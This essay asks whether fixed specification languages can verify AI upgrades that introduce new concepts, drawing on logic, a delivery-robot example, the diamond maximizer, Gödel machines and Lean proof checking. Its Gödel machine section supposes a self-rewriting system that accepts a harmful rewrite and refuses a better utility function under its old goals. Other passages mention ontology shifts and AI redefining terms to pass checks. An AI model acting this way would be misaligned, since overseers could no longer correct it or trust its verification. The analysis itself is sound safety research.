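# Whether upgrades that introduce new concepts outrun any fixed specification language

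## What a specification language is, and what counts as a new concept

A specification states precisely what a system must or must not do, so that someone can check the system against it. Engineers write specifications for lifts, microchips and flight controllers, and some AI safety researchers want to write them for AI systems, including systems that improve themselves. An upgrade here means a change to a system's code, weights (the learned numbers inside a neural network) or methods that is meant to make the system more capable. If people use a specification to decide which upgrades to accept, they have to write it before the upgrades arrive, in the terms they have at the time. The upgraded system may then use concepts that nobody had a term for when the specification was written.

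People disagree about whether that defeats the test. Some think a fixed language falls further behind with each upgrade. Others think one well-chosen language will always be enough, or that the language can grow along with the system. Much of the disagreement depends on what makes a concept new. This isn't obvious, because many new words only abbreviate what the old ones could already express.

### Specifications, languages and verifiers

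A request in ordinary English can be clear enough to act on without being a specification. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. Given the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one program returns 1, 2, 3, 4. Another, equally faithful to the English, removes both 2s and returns 1, 3, 4. Two short formal conditions make up a specification that rules out the first program: every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input, and every number that occurs exactly once in the input is in the result. Verification is the separate job of checking that a program meets the specification, and the procedure that does this is the verifier. It may run tests, which cover finitely many inputs, or look for a proof, which covers all of them.

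A specification language consists of the vocabulary, grammar and rules of meaning that people use to write specifications. The vocabulary is the language's basic terms, such as "list" or "occurs in". A logic adds words like "and", "not" and "for every", with rules for building longer statements from shorter ones and for deriving one statement from others. A theory is a set of statements in the language that its users accept, such as the laws of arithmetic or a model of how brakes behave. A proof derives further statements from the theory.

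*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes the standard set-up, in which a verifier takes three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property. The verifier checks whether the property holds and, if it doesn't, usually produces a counterexample, which is a run of the system that breaks the property. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes a similar arrangement for advanced AI, with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The specification uses the terms of the world model, so it cannot mention any feature of the world that the world model cannot represent.

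### Definitions and designations

Most terms in a specification get their meaning from other terms, but the most basic ones can't. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) uses family relations as an example. Given "male", "female" and "parent", you can write formulas that define "aunt", "second cousin" and the rest. No formula explains "parent" itself, so somebody has to say in plain words which facts in the world it refers to.

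Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson made the distinction between definitions and designations part of a general framework in "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997). Zave recalls that they felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they understood such basic matters better. In the University of Waterloo's course page *Terminology*, a definition is a formal description of a term using other defined or designated terms, and a designation is an informal description of what a basic formal term means in the environment.

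Whether a term is defined or designated affects what a language can express, as Jackson's warehouse example shows. Suppose the only designated term is "stock movement", an event in which some number of widgets enters or leaves the building. "Expected stock" can then be defined as the sum of all movements so far. The new term is convenient, but anything it expresses could already be expressed as sums of movements. "Actual stock", the number of widgets on the shelves, needs its own designation because somebody has to count them. The language needs this second designated term to state that actual and expected stock agree, in other words that nobody is stealing widgets.

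A flawless formula can also misdescribe the world if its designations are vague. Jackson cites the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a panel light indicated that a valve was shut when it was open. The light tracked the current in the electromagnet that worked the valve, and nobody had defined precisely what "valve shut" meant. Jackson accepts that no designation is perfect, but it has to be good enough for the world as it will be during the system's working life. This is harder to achieve when upgrades keep changing what the system does.

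### Two ways to add a term

One way to extend a language is what logicians call a definitional extension, which adds a term as an abbreviation. In an arithmetic example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *G* holds of a number *x* just when *x* > 3 and *x* < 10. Any sentence containing *G* can then be rewritten without *G*, with no loss of meaning.

A conservative extension meets a weaker condition. It adds terms and axioms without making any new statement in the old vocabulary provable. For example, we can add to the same arithmetic a name *c* with the single axiom that *c* lies between 3 and 10. Arithmetic already proves that such numbers exist, so the axiom yields no new theorems in the old vocabulary. But *c* is not an abbreviation, because the theory doesn't determine whether it is 4, 9 or another number in that range. Every definitional extension is conservative, but this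 example shows that the converse is false.

Some additions fail even the weaker condition. The encyclopedia's example is an attempted definition in which *G* holds of *x* just when *x* > *y* and *x* < 10, with *y* left open. *G* is then true of 5 when *y* is 1 and false of 5 when *y* is 7, so the theory contains a contradiction. In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, including false ones about the old terms.

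Both properties are relative to the starting language, so the same addition can be harmless in one language and not in another. Programming-language designers make a similar distinction. In *Extensibility in Programming Languages*, Nicolajsen (2025) credits Standish with separating extensions that programmers can express within the language, those they cannot, and changes to how the language interprets existing expressions.

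### A delivery robot and three kinds of newness

Suppose a delivery robot's specification language has ordinary arithmetic and three basic terms, which are position, speed and obstacle. Each object in a scene has one position and one speed. The robot's makers accept a simple theory of its brakes, in which it slows at a constant 5 metres per second squared.

An upgrade might add a planner that reasons about "stopping distance". The old specification never used the phrase, but the concept is definable, meaning that, given the accepted theory, it is equivalent to a formula in the existing vocabulary. Stopping distance is speed squared over twice the braking rate, so a robot moving at 10 m/s and braking at 5 m/s² needs 10 metres. The rule "stopping distance must never exceed the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead" therefore becomes a statement about speeds and positions that the old language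 could already express. The equivalence holds only where the accepted theory does. It fails on wet leaves, where the brakes work less well, so a concept of stopping distance that covers all surfaces would need some term for grip.

A second upgrade introduces "pedestrian about to step out". Picture two scenes. In both, a person stands still at the kerb, half a metre from the road, and everything else is in the same place and moving at the same speed. In one scene the person is reading a phone with their back to the traffic. In the other they have turned to the road and are watching for a gap. Every formula in the robot's language takes its truth value from positions, speeds and obstacles, so every formula is true of both scenes or false of both. "About to step out" is true of only one. No formula, however long, can be equivalent to it. (A theorem of logic, for another section, says when the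 absence of such a pair guarantees a definition.)

Engineers who try to predict when real pedestrians will cross use cues like those that separate the two scenes. The predictor in *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion* (2026) takes gaze direction, head orientation and hesitation as inputs alongside position. *Eye Gaze-Informed and Context-Aware Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction in Shared Spaces* (2026) reports a virtual-reality experiment with automated shuttles in which adding head orientation lowered prediction error, though mostly by only 2 or 3 per cent. Motion clearly provides much of the predictive information. Landry and Akhloufi (2025), in *TrajFusionNet*, combine pedestrian trajectory and vehicle speed with scene images, and report the best results on the three most commonly used datasets.

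A formula about positions and speeds might well be a good proxy for "about to step out", but it would not be a definition. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* warns that a proxy which tracks a concept well in normal situations may stop tracking it once a system optimises against the proxy.

A better objection is that a language that can also talk about time can express "this person's position will be in the road within two seconds" using only old terms. That sentence captures the outcome but not the person's present state, which the robot has to react to and which can be there even if a friend pulls the person back. For some specifications the outcome is enough, and those do not need the new concept.

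Some upgrades fall between these two. Suppose the robot's language had terms for the value of each pixel in its camera image, and an upgrade introduced the concept "pedestrian". There are finitely many possible images, so in principle a formula could list every image that people would judge to contain a pedestrian. But for a one-megapixel colour camera, the number of possible images has more than seven million digits. *CAMUS* (2019), a proposal for using simulators to specify perception systems, describes the difficulty in terms of the inputs: every grid of pixel values is technically an image, but few of them make sense, and nobody can describe which ones do.

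Shorter formulas tend to rely on terms that need defining as much as the original concept does. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) considers a condition for "pedestrian" that requires two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected and standing. This excludes a person in a wheelchair. More seriously, "leg" and "torso" are no easier to find in a grid of pixels than "pedestrian" was, so the formula is logically well formed but gives a verifier nothing to check against an image.

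One option is to use a trained network in place of the formula. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) replaces a logical description of the shapes, colours and positions of stop signs with a second network that recognises the signs. Strictly, such a network is still a formula over pixels, but an enormous one. A machine can evaluate it, but it fails the automotive report's condition that a person who examines a specification can understand its limits. Any mistakes the network makes about stop signs also become mistakes in the specification.

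A new concept may therefore be definable briefly, like stopping distance; definable only at unmanageable length, like "pedestrian" in terms of pixels; or not definable at all, like "about to step out" in terms of positions and speeds. Which case applies depends on the language as well as the concept. If the robot's language also had terms for pixels, "about to step out" might become definable at unmanageable length, to the extent that the signs of it are visible in the images.

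### The specification gap

The specification gap is the set of an upgrade's features that affect whether it should be accepted but that the specification language cannot express. For example, an upgraded robot might store its maps using an internal concept that no human term matches. If that concept doesn't affect anything people care about, it isn't part of the gap.

Seshia and colleagues rely on this point. They think it may be impossible to specify what it takes for a car's vision module to recognise humans, but straightforward to require that the car keep a minimum distance from every object. The automotive report uses a cruder rule of this kind, which treats anything less than eight feet tall as a pedestrian. Such rules are stricter than necessary, which lets a specification with a limited vocabulary cover cases that would otherwise need a richer one.

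This strictness can block good upgrades. A robot that can tell who is about to step out can safely pass the phone reader at full speed. A rule that treats everybody at the kerb as about to step out would reject that upgrade for the behaviour that makes it better. A looser rule would accept it, but would also accept a bad upgrade that speeds past the wrong person. If the scenes match in every other way, no rule in the old vocabulary can tell the two upgrades apart by which person each slows down for, so the gap is real and leads to wrong rejections or wrong acceptances.

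A badly drafted specification is a different problem from a language that cannot express the right condition. Lahiri describes a machine-written specification for finding the elements that two lists share, which expert reviewers had labelled "strong". It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, but did not require every shared element to appear in the result, so a program that always returned an empty list would pass. The language could already express the right condition, and replacing "if" with "if and only if" fixed the specification.

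Some concepts can be defined in a specification language, but only at unmanageable length. By definition these fall outside the gap, though for anyone who has to write or read the specification they might as well be inside it. Estimates of whether the gap grows with capability will depend on whether these concepts are counted as part of it.

### Inexpressible, unprovable, undecidable

Three different problems can prevent a verifier from approving an upgrade, and each needs a different fix. The specification language may not be the cause.

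A statement is inexpressible in a language if no formula of the language has its meaning. For example, "The robot slows down for anyone about to step out" is inexpressible in a language whose only basic terms are position, speed and obstacle. To express it, the language needs a new basic term, with a designation that ties the term to the world. More computing power or a better prover would not make the statement expressible.

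A statement can also be expressible but unprovable from the accepted theory. "The robot never touches an obstacle" uses only old terms, but nobody can prove it if the theory puts no limit on how fast obstacles can move, because one might always dart out too quickly. The theory is missing an axiom, such as a cap on obstacles' speed. Adding axioms does not fill every such gap, however. Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent theory that includes a modest amount of arithmetic, and whose axioms a machine could list, leaves some statements in its own language neither provable nor refutable.

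*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes the same fallback when a proof is lacking and when the behaviour can't be defined formally, which is to estimate an upper limit on the probability of harm. This is sensible when a proof is missing, but it works less well when a definition is missing, because the estimate still needs something, perhaps a panel of human judges, to settle what counts as harm.

A family of questions is undecidable if no single procedure correctly answers yes or no to every question in it. The classic example, which Turing proved undecidable in 1936, is whether an arbitrary program will ever finish running. We can state in a suitable language that the robot's new route planner always finishes, and we can often prove it for a particular planner. But no verifier can give the right answer for every possible planner.

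The more a specification language can express, the more likely it is that no procedure can decide every statement in it. For example, a procedure exists for whole-number arithmetic with addition alone, but not for arithmetic with both addition and multiplication. Seshia and colleagues therefore ask for formalisms with efficient decision procedures, which conflicts with the wish for a language that can express everything. A common compromise is to accept an upgrade only if it comes with a proof that it meets the specification. A finished proof can be checked mechanically even where no general method could have found it, but this rule will reject some upgrades that meet the specification because their makers cannot prove it.

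## The view that a fixed language falls further behind with each upgrade

The most pessimistic view of fixed specification languages is that they cover less of what matters after every upgrade. The argument for it has four premises:

1. Capable systems form new concepts.
2. Some of these concepts cannot be stated in the old vocabulary.
3. A verifier can check only what its language states.
4. The part of an upgrade that matters and that the verifier cannot check grows with capability.

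If all four are true, the specification gap widens with each upgrade, and a verifier that assesses the first upgrade well will assess later ones worse. No author seems to have stated all four together, so readers have to assemble the argument from writing about AI goals, self-improving programs and machine concepts, much of which had other aims.

### Evidence that bears on the premises

Researchers can investigate whether capable systems form new concepts by looking inside trained networks and comparing what they find with human concepts. Some researchers already call for new words to name what machines represent. The history of science offers indirect evidence, since scientists have often needed concepts that their predecessors lacked.

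Whether the old vocabulary can state these concepts is a question of logic. The two scenes at the kerb settle it for "about to step out" in a language of positions, speeds and obstacles, but it is harder to settle for richer languages. Theorems about when a concept is definable are directly relevant, as are cases in which engineers found that their formal language could not express a requirement.

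The premise about verifiers is close to true by definition, because a verifier that works on formulas cannot check a condition that no formula expresses. But a rule in old terms, such as one requiring a car to keep its distance from every object, can still prevent much of the harm. How much the premise matters depends on how often such rules fail and whether their terms still refer to the right things after an upgrade.

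The growth claim does not follow from the other three. Suppose the delivery robot's first upgrade introduces "about to step out", and the next fifty improve its braking, parking and choice of routes, using new concepts that can all be defined from positions and speeds. The first three claims are true of this robot, yet the gap is the same size after fifty-one upgrades as after one. The gap grows only if upgrades keep introducing concepts the language cannot express, those concepts affect whether people should accept the upgrade, and they arrive faster than old ones drop out of use. To show that this happens, somebody would have to measure one language against several generations of a system.

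### The diamond maximizer

The best-known example of a system whose concepts stop matching its goal is a machine that makes diamonds. *Ontology identification problem*, an undated article on the AI alignment website Arbital, uses diamond because people seem able to define it exactly. A carbon atom is part of a diamond if it has covalent bonds to four other carbon atoms, so measuring the amount of diamond in the world means counting such atoms. The article also assumes that the machine has unlimited computing power, to set other difficulties aside.

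Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei, and they build a machine that always models the world as an arrangement of atoms. Each atom in the model has a type number (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms bound to it. The goal is then easy to program. The machine counts the type-6 atoms whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 atoms, and chooses the actions with the highest expected count.

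Then the machine gets experimental results that only nuclear and quantum physics explain. A person would conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus of six protons with electrons around it, and would keep making diamonds. The machine can't do this, because it can only consider worlds in which atoms are basic. The simplest such world that fits the results contains an enormous computer, built of basic atoms, which simulates quantum physics and feeds the output to the machine's camera. The machine will therefore try to increase the amount of diamond in the imaginary world outside that computer. It isn't clear what it would actually do, but there is no reason to expect it to make diamonds.

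The programmers could instead let the machine learn any model. Arbital's example is AIXI, an idealised agent that weighs every computable explanation of its observations. The best explanation might contain a perfect model of every atom, but it is an arbitrary program, and there is no general rule for finding the diamonds in it. The programmers therefore cannot write the goal in terms of an ontology they leave open, but they may choose the wrong one if they fix it in advance.

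They could not have avoided the problem by writing "six protons", since they had never heard of protons. Programmers today could write that, but physicists have known about quantum fields for less than a century and may yet find something more fundamental. According to Arbital, the problem would probably arise even without such a discovery. A practical machine would describe the world at several levels, using wings for aerodynamics and atoms for chemistry, and it would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it found new physics.

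Arbital calls the missing repair "utility rebinding" and reports no known formula for it, although Peter de Blanc's 2011 paper on ontological crises proposes a way to map an old ontology onto a new one. Even a good method would leave some choices open. Carbon-14 has six protons and forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon, but has two extra neutrons. The programmers never decided whether it counts as carbon, because they had no term for neutrons.

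The example supports the premises that systems form new concepts and that an old vocabulary may be unable to state them. It describes only one change of physics, so it provides no evidence that the gap widens with each upgrade. It may also be a poor forecast, since Arbital allows that programmers might keep up by reading each change to the machine's model, if the changes come slowly enough or leave some levels intact. A commenter on the article calls the problem an artefact of the toy example, which tempts people to write down a model of the world and say what diamond is in it. The commenter argues that whatever process taught a machine what a "programmer" is could go on working after the machine's physics changed. This does little to defend fixed vocabularies, because it is a reason not to write goals in one.

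### The Gödel machine

Like the diamond maximizer, the Gödel machine has a fixed goal, but it also has a procedure for accepting upgrades. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for rewrites, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

The machine starts with axioms in a formal language. Some describe its hardware, for instance how each instruction changes the memory. Others describe its initial program, its makers' assumptions about the environment, and the rewards and penalties for various events. Others define utility, typically as the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life. One part of the program works on the task while another, the proof searcher, runs programs that generate proofs. It looks for a theorem stating that switching to a given new program now would bring higher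 expected utility than continuing to search. When it finds such a theorem, the machine switches.

The option of continuing to search includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so Schmidhuber can prove that, if the axioms are consistent, each accepted rewrite is better than waiting for another. The proof of usefulness must also account for any further rewrites the new program would make, so the machine should not accept a change that leads to a destructive one.

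The machine can also modify its axioms. Schmidhuber's example is replacing or supplementing them with theorems that already follow from them, which speeds up later proofs but makes nothing new provable. Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, treat this example as a rule and conclude that the machine "remains bound to the deductive closure of its starting formalism", meaning whatever follows from its first axioms. Schmidhuber's rule is a little looser. The machine could adopt an axiom that does not follow from the old ones if it first proved, from the old ones, that doing so raises utility as the old utility function measures it. Changes to the utility function have to pass the same test.

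The machine can read its own memory, including sensor inputs, and add what it observes as theorems. These theorems all have the form "this stretch of memory held this string of bits at this time." Observation therefore adds statements to the machine's theory but no terms to its vocabulary.

Even so, this vocabulary is much less restrictive than the delivery robot's. It can describe any program as a string of bits, so it needs no term for "about to step out" to describe a planner that uses that concept. The machine could accept that planner if it proved that the planner raises expected reward. Schmidhuber concedes that the machine must ignore improvements whose usefulness it cannot prove, for example because its axioms are too weak. But stronger axioms in the same language might fix that, so the Gödel machine is better evidence that a fixed theory limits upgrades than that a fixed vocabulary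 does. Schmidhuber's claim that humans cannot do much either when a rewrite's usefulness has no proof seems too strong, since engineers often adopt changes because they worked in trials.

### Refusing good upgrades and accepting bad ones

A verifier that uses a fixed language, as the Gödel machine's does, may reject a good upgrade if the language cannot express the upgrade's benefits. It may also accept a harmful upgrade if the language cannot express the harm.

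Suppose the delivery robot is a Gödel machine whose axioms describe people only by position and speed. A new planner can distinguish the person reading a phone from the person watching for a gap. The robot cannot prove from its axioms that this planner is worth adopting, so it keeps the old one.

Schmidhuber's own example of an event that brings punishment, a robot bumping into an obstacle, can illustrate the opposite failure. If collisions are the only harm that the utility function penalises, then a rewrite that sends the robot past people at speed, a few centimetres away, saves time without lowering utility. Once the machine has a proof of that, it will accept the rewrite, even if the robot frightens people off the pavement. The machine won't correct the omission itself, because a utility function that also penalised frightening people would slow the robot down, which is worse under the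 old function. Schmidhuber's rule for keeping out bogus utility functions would therefore reject a better one. Asking for stricter proofs would not help, because the proof is already correct.

Verifiers can also accept changes that aren't improvements, or reject ones that are, for reasons unrelated to vocabulary. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no automatic procedure that always reaches a decision can accept every improvement and reject everything else. They construct a program that runs the procedure on itself, then does badly if the procedure accepts it and well if the procedure rejects it, so either answer is wrong. They also prove that a verifier that relies on proofs, as the Gödel machine does, must miss infinitely many improvements.

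Moser and colleagues show how harmful updates can also get through. For example, suppose a test gives a program ten tasks, each with a time limit. The original program can solve all ten, but too slowly, so it scores 0. Each update makes the program fast on one more task but unable to solve another. After five updates, the score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the program can solve has fallen from 10 to 5. A longer time limit would reveal this decline, but giving a verifier more time wouldn't add a term that its language lacks. So refusing good upgrades or accepting bad ones doesn't by itself show that a verifier's language is at fault.

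*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) isolates the effect of fixed rules in a small experiment. An agent repairs logic programs that combine eight inputs through a tree of seven operations, each of which can be AND, OR or XOR. If the agent may change only the four operations nearest the inputs, it can produce 3⁴ = 81 different functions. If it may change all seven, it can produce 3⁷ = 2,187. Showing the agent where its failed attempts went wrong cut the average number of calls to the verifier from 41 to about 6 with four changeable operations, and from 1,094 to about 10 with seven. This feedback helped the agent find solutions sooner, but did not expand the set of functions it could produce in either case. The parallel with language is only partial, because Lu's limits apply to which edits are allowed, and the verifier can express all 2,187 targets from the start.

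Developers also seem to pass over improvements they cannot formally check. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MetaRSI / RSI2*, surveyed 45 self-improving systems and found that 69 per cent improve against a target that a machine can check, such as a test suite or an answer key. They also counted 55 self-improvement loops across 22 domains. In 53 of them, the domain's work can be checked by running tests, by simulation or by reproducing a reported result. Economics, clinical decision support, law, history and philosophy together had only one loop, a narrow one in law, although AI models score about as well on knowledge of these subjects as on many where loops are common. Experts can still grade work in these fields against a written rubric, so the fields may lack an easy way to check work rather than the vocabulary to specify it.

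### Who says that the gap grows

*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an undated essay hosted by the University of Chicago, comes closest to stating the growth claim outright. It argues that an AI system's concepts will "increasingly diverge from ours" as the system becomes more advanced, if reality is very different from how human concepts depict it and strongly shapes what the system learns. The essay is about whether people will be able to interpret such a system. Its conclusion would apply to specification languages only if the diverging concepts also couldn't be expressed in those languages and were relevant to whether an upgrade is acceptable.

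The author expects some AI concepts to diverge from human ones, but not others. Once a system can reliably recognise dogs or tables, the author thinks its concepts of them are unlikely to become more alien, because there may be no better way to identify a dog than by the features humans use. Concepts in physics and mathematics are more likely to diverge. Physicists have replaced the ancient Greeks' account of matter, while the concept of a dog has hardly changed. The author also expects AI systems to invent many concepts for special purposes, as people invented the concept of a pawn for chess. On this account, a rule about keeping away from people should last longer than one written in terms of today's physics.

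Hegelich and colleagues argue that any system with fixed purposes eventually stops improving. Part of their case is that combining a finite stock of purposes with "and", "or" and "not" produces only finitely many different ones. That is correct, but most specification languages also have arithmetic and phrases like "for every", which let them express infinitely many conditions. Like the robot's language, these languages may still be unable to express the one condition that matters, but that doesn't follow from the counting argument.

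Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, defends keeping the safety criterion fixed while the system changes, because a criterion that adapted to whatever the system did would approve everything. The paper also proves that a checker that examines only a set of inputs chosen in advance will miss some harmful change outside that set. But the proof gives no reason to think that such a checker misses more when the system is more capable.

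Anyone who claims that the gap grows with each upgrade has to specify how they measure it. Suppose 100 features of an early system matter to whether people should accept it, and the language cannot express 5 of them. For a later system, 1,000 features matter and the language cannot express 20. The number of inexpressible features has quadrupled, but their share has fallen from 5 to 2 per cent. Neither figure measures the danger, since one inexpressible feature could do more harm than the other 19 together.

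## The view that one fixed language is enough

Someone can accept that capable systems keep forming new concepts and still think that one fixed specification language will always be enough. The language might be able to define each new concept when it arises, or the specification might never need to mention it. Mathematics and the theory of description length support the first possibility. Software engineers have long relied on the second, specifying what a system does and ignoring how it does it. Little of this work was about self-improving AI, so it applies to upgrades mostly by analogy.

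### How Lean grows by definition

Mathematicians have introduced many concepts over the past century while building on much the same foundations. Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, shows how this works. Its kernel does the checking. *What is the kernel?*, a guide for programmers who want to write their own checker, describes the kernel as the minimum machinery for constructing and checking expressions in Lean's logic. The kernel handles a few kinds of expression, such as variables, functions and "for all" statements, and has fixed rules for combining them.

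Users add concepts by defining them. Suppose someone defines a prime as a whole number greater than 1 whose only divisors are 1 and itself. As Carneiro explains in *Lean4Lean*, Lean's kernel checks that the definition is well formed, then stores the new name with an equation setting it equal to its definition. Later proofs can swap one for the other, so this is a definitional extension. Someone else can then use "prime" to define "twin primes". Carneiro's independent version of the kernel took just under an hour to check Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and everything it depends on.

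Users can also invent automated methods for finding proofs. According to The Lean Language Reference, each method has to produce a proof in the core language for the kernel to check, so a faulty method cannot make the kernel accept a false theorem. AI developers could use the same arrangement for upgrades. The upgraded system could reason with any concepts, as long as it produced a proof in the old language.

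Lean users can also add a term by declaring it as an axiom, though mathematicians mostly avoid this. The kernel then stores the term's type but no equation for it. "About to step out" could enter Lean this way, as a property of people. The kernel would check any proof that used the term, but nothing in Lean would determine which people have the property. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* allows three standard axioms and treats a proof that relies on any others as incomplete. Mathematics is therefore good evidence that definitions can express many new concepts once all the basic terms are in place. It is weaker evidence about streets and pedestrians, where a new concept may need a designation.

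The kernel does change occasionally. Carneiro reports that Lean 4 added features such as faster arithmetic on large numbers, mainly for performance, and that these additions introduced errors. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) describes a bug, fixed that July, that let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of any statement. Neither case involved a concept that Lean's language could not express, though both are reasons to use several independent checkers.

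### The Unique Games proof

In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a Lean version. The proof is a useful test case because it contains a construction that specialists had never seen.

The conjecture, which Subhash Khot posed in 2002, is about a kind of colouring puzzle. Each variable gets one of *k* colours. Each constraint links two variables, and once you have coloured one of them, exactly one colour for the other satisfies the constraint. If some colouring satisfies every constraint, it is easy to find, because the colour of one variable forces the colours of all those connected to it. The conjecture concerns puzzles where perfection is impossible. For any small fraction ε, it states that there is a number of colours *k* for which the following task is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check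 quickly:

- tell puzzles in which some colouring satisfies at least 1 − ε of the constraints from puzzles in which no colouring satisfies more than ε of them.

If ε is 1 per cent, the task is to tell whether 99 per cent or only 1 per cent of the constraints can be satisfied. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) summarises the point as the difficulty of satisfying many constraints at once, even when a poor approximation would do.

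Khot could write all of this in terms that computer scientists already used, but the proof is much less familiar. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, as saying that it "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". A code here is a way of writing a short label as a long string so that a test can catch errors by reading only a few places in the string. Moshkovitz could tell that the new code was neither the long code nor the short code, which were both established, and called it "alien craziness". The day after the release, Aaronson thought that almost none of the proofs OpenAI had published had yet been understood by any human.

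Lean could check the proof anyway. Every construction in the Lean version had to be defined using older terms, and nobody who stated the conjecture had to foresee any of them. If the conjecture is the specification and the proof is the upgrade, a fixed language was enough to express a concept that seemed alien to an expert.

This result was almost inevitable, though, because a concept that nobody could define in Lean would never appear in a proof that Lean accepts. The case is better evidence for the narrower claim that a concept's strangeness to experts is a poor sign that the language can't express it. The case also depends on people wanting to know whether an old statement was true. "The robot never touches an obstacle" is an old statement, and a planner could come with a proof of it whatever concepts the planner uses. "The robot slows down for anyone about to step out" differs because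 the requirement itself contains the new concept.

### Whether the statement means what people intended

Even in mathematics, somebody has to check that a formal statement is the one people had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, uses Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. According to the theorem, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers and *n* is at least 3. A short Lean version compiles and looks right, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

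People would soon discover a mistake that made a statement impossible to prove. Mistakes that make a statement too weak are harder to discover, since they make the proof easier. For example, a program could satisfy one specification in Lahiri's work by always returning an empty list. The Lean community guide also warns that a user can name any complicated statement "TheRiemannHypothesis" and prove it.

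An expert can check a few lines of definitions by reading them, but some statements depend on thousands. The Xena post describes a formal proof, by the company Axiom, of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a large class of symmetries. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions in a library written by AI. The post's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional entries in the list. The author thinks that by far the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. That makes sense for an exact list, because a wrong entry would probably have made the theorem false. A proof is much weaker evidence that a safety specification is right, because leaving something out of its definition of "harm" makes the proof easier.

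Lean's developers have a procedure for proofs from untrusted sources, and they mention unaligned AI as one reason to use it. As The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains, a trusted person first writes a file that contains the theorem's statement but no proof. The other party submits a proof, and a tool called comparator checks three things:

- the two statements match exactly, including every definition they rely on
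- every kernel in use accepts the proof
- the proof uses no forbidden axioms.

This is close to an acceptance test for upgrades, and it stops a system from quietly redefining a term in its own favour. It still depends on the trusted file having no mistakes.

Without a check like this, people may think Lean code proves more than it does. According to the Xena post, 290 OpenAI theorems came with Lean code, and for about 38 of them (13 per cent) the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. For Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, the main theorem in the code is only a corollary in the paper.

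The Lean proof may also differ from the written one even when both prove the same theorem. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave a chatbot a faulty argument that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The argument factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When asked to put the argument into Lean, the chatbot returned a valid proof that used the correct factors. Lean accepted this proof, but the original argument was still wrong. They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids, where an estimate in the written proof needs four extra derivatives and the closest Lean version needs five.

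Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct. For an acceptance test, that might be enough. But if people approve an upgrade partly because its makers have explained how it works, they should know that the proof may not cover the explanation. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than deciding whether a program will ever finish running. If so, no automatic translator can always work out what people meant.

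DeMillo and Lipton (2026) criticise automated proof more broadly in *The Industrialization of Noise*. They count specification among its three fatal weaknesses, and think a theorem deserves belief only after people have read, criticised and absorbed it. That standard seems too demanding for upgrades, because engineers can rely on a checked proof even if nobody would want to teach it. But they must understand the statement being proved, which takes longer the more definitions it depends on.

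### Universal languages and the length of descriptions

A theorem about description length seems to make the choice of language almost irrelevant. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently arrived at versions of it in the 1960s. It applies to universal languages, which are programming languages in which you can write an interpreter for any other programming language.

Let *K*_U(*x*) be the length in bits of the shortest program in language U that prints the string *x*. The invariance theorem states that for any two universal languages U and V there is a constant *c* such that, for every string *x*,

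|*K*_U(*x*) − *K*_V(*x*)| ≤ *c*.

The proof relies on U being universal, which means somebody can write an interpreter for V in it. Placing that interpreter in front of V's shortest program for *x* gives a U program that prints *x*. If the interpreter is 1,000,000 bits long and V's shortest program is 5,000 bits, U's shortest program is at most 1,005,000 bits. The same interpreter works for every *x*, so the extra length never exceeds 1,000,000 bits. Swapping the languages gives a bound in the other direction, and *c* is the larger of the two.

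For upgrades, the argument implies that the old language can describe anything the new system can, with a fixed amount of added length. A specification that used a thousand of the system's concepts would need the interpreter only once. This is a serious reply to the view that a fixed language automatically fails when a new concept appears. The interpreter is one long definition that makes later ones short, which resembles how Lean's users work.

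The constant can be enormous, however. For a billion-bit string with no pattern, we can design a language V that prints the string when given the one-bit program "1". If a program starts with "0", V drops the 0 and runs the rest as a U program. V is universal and describes the string in one bit, while U needs about a billion, so the constant for this pair of languages must be about a billion.

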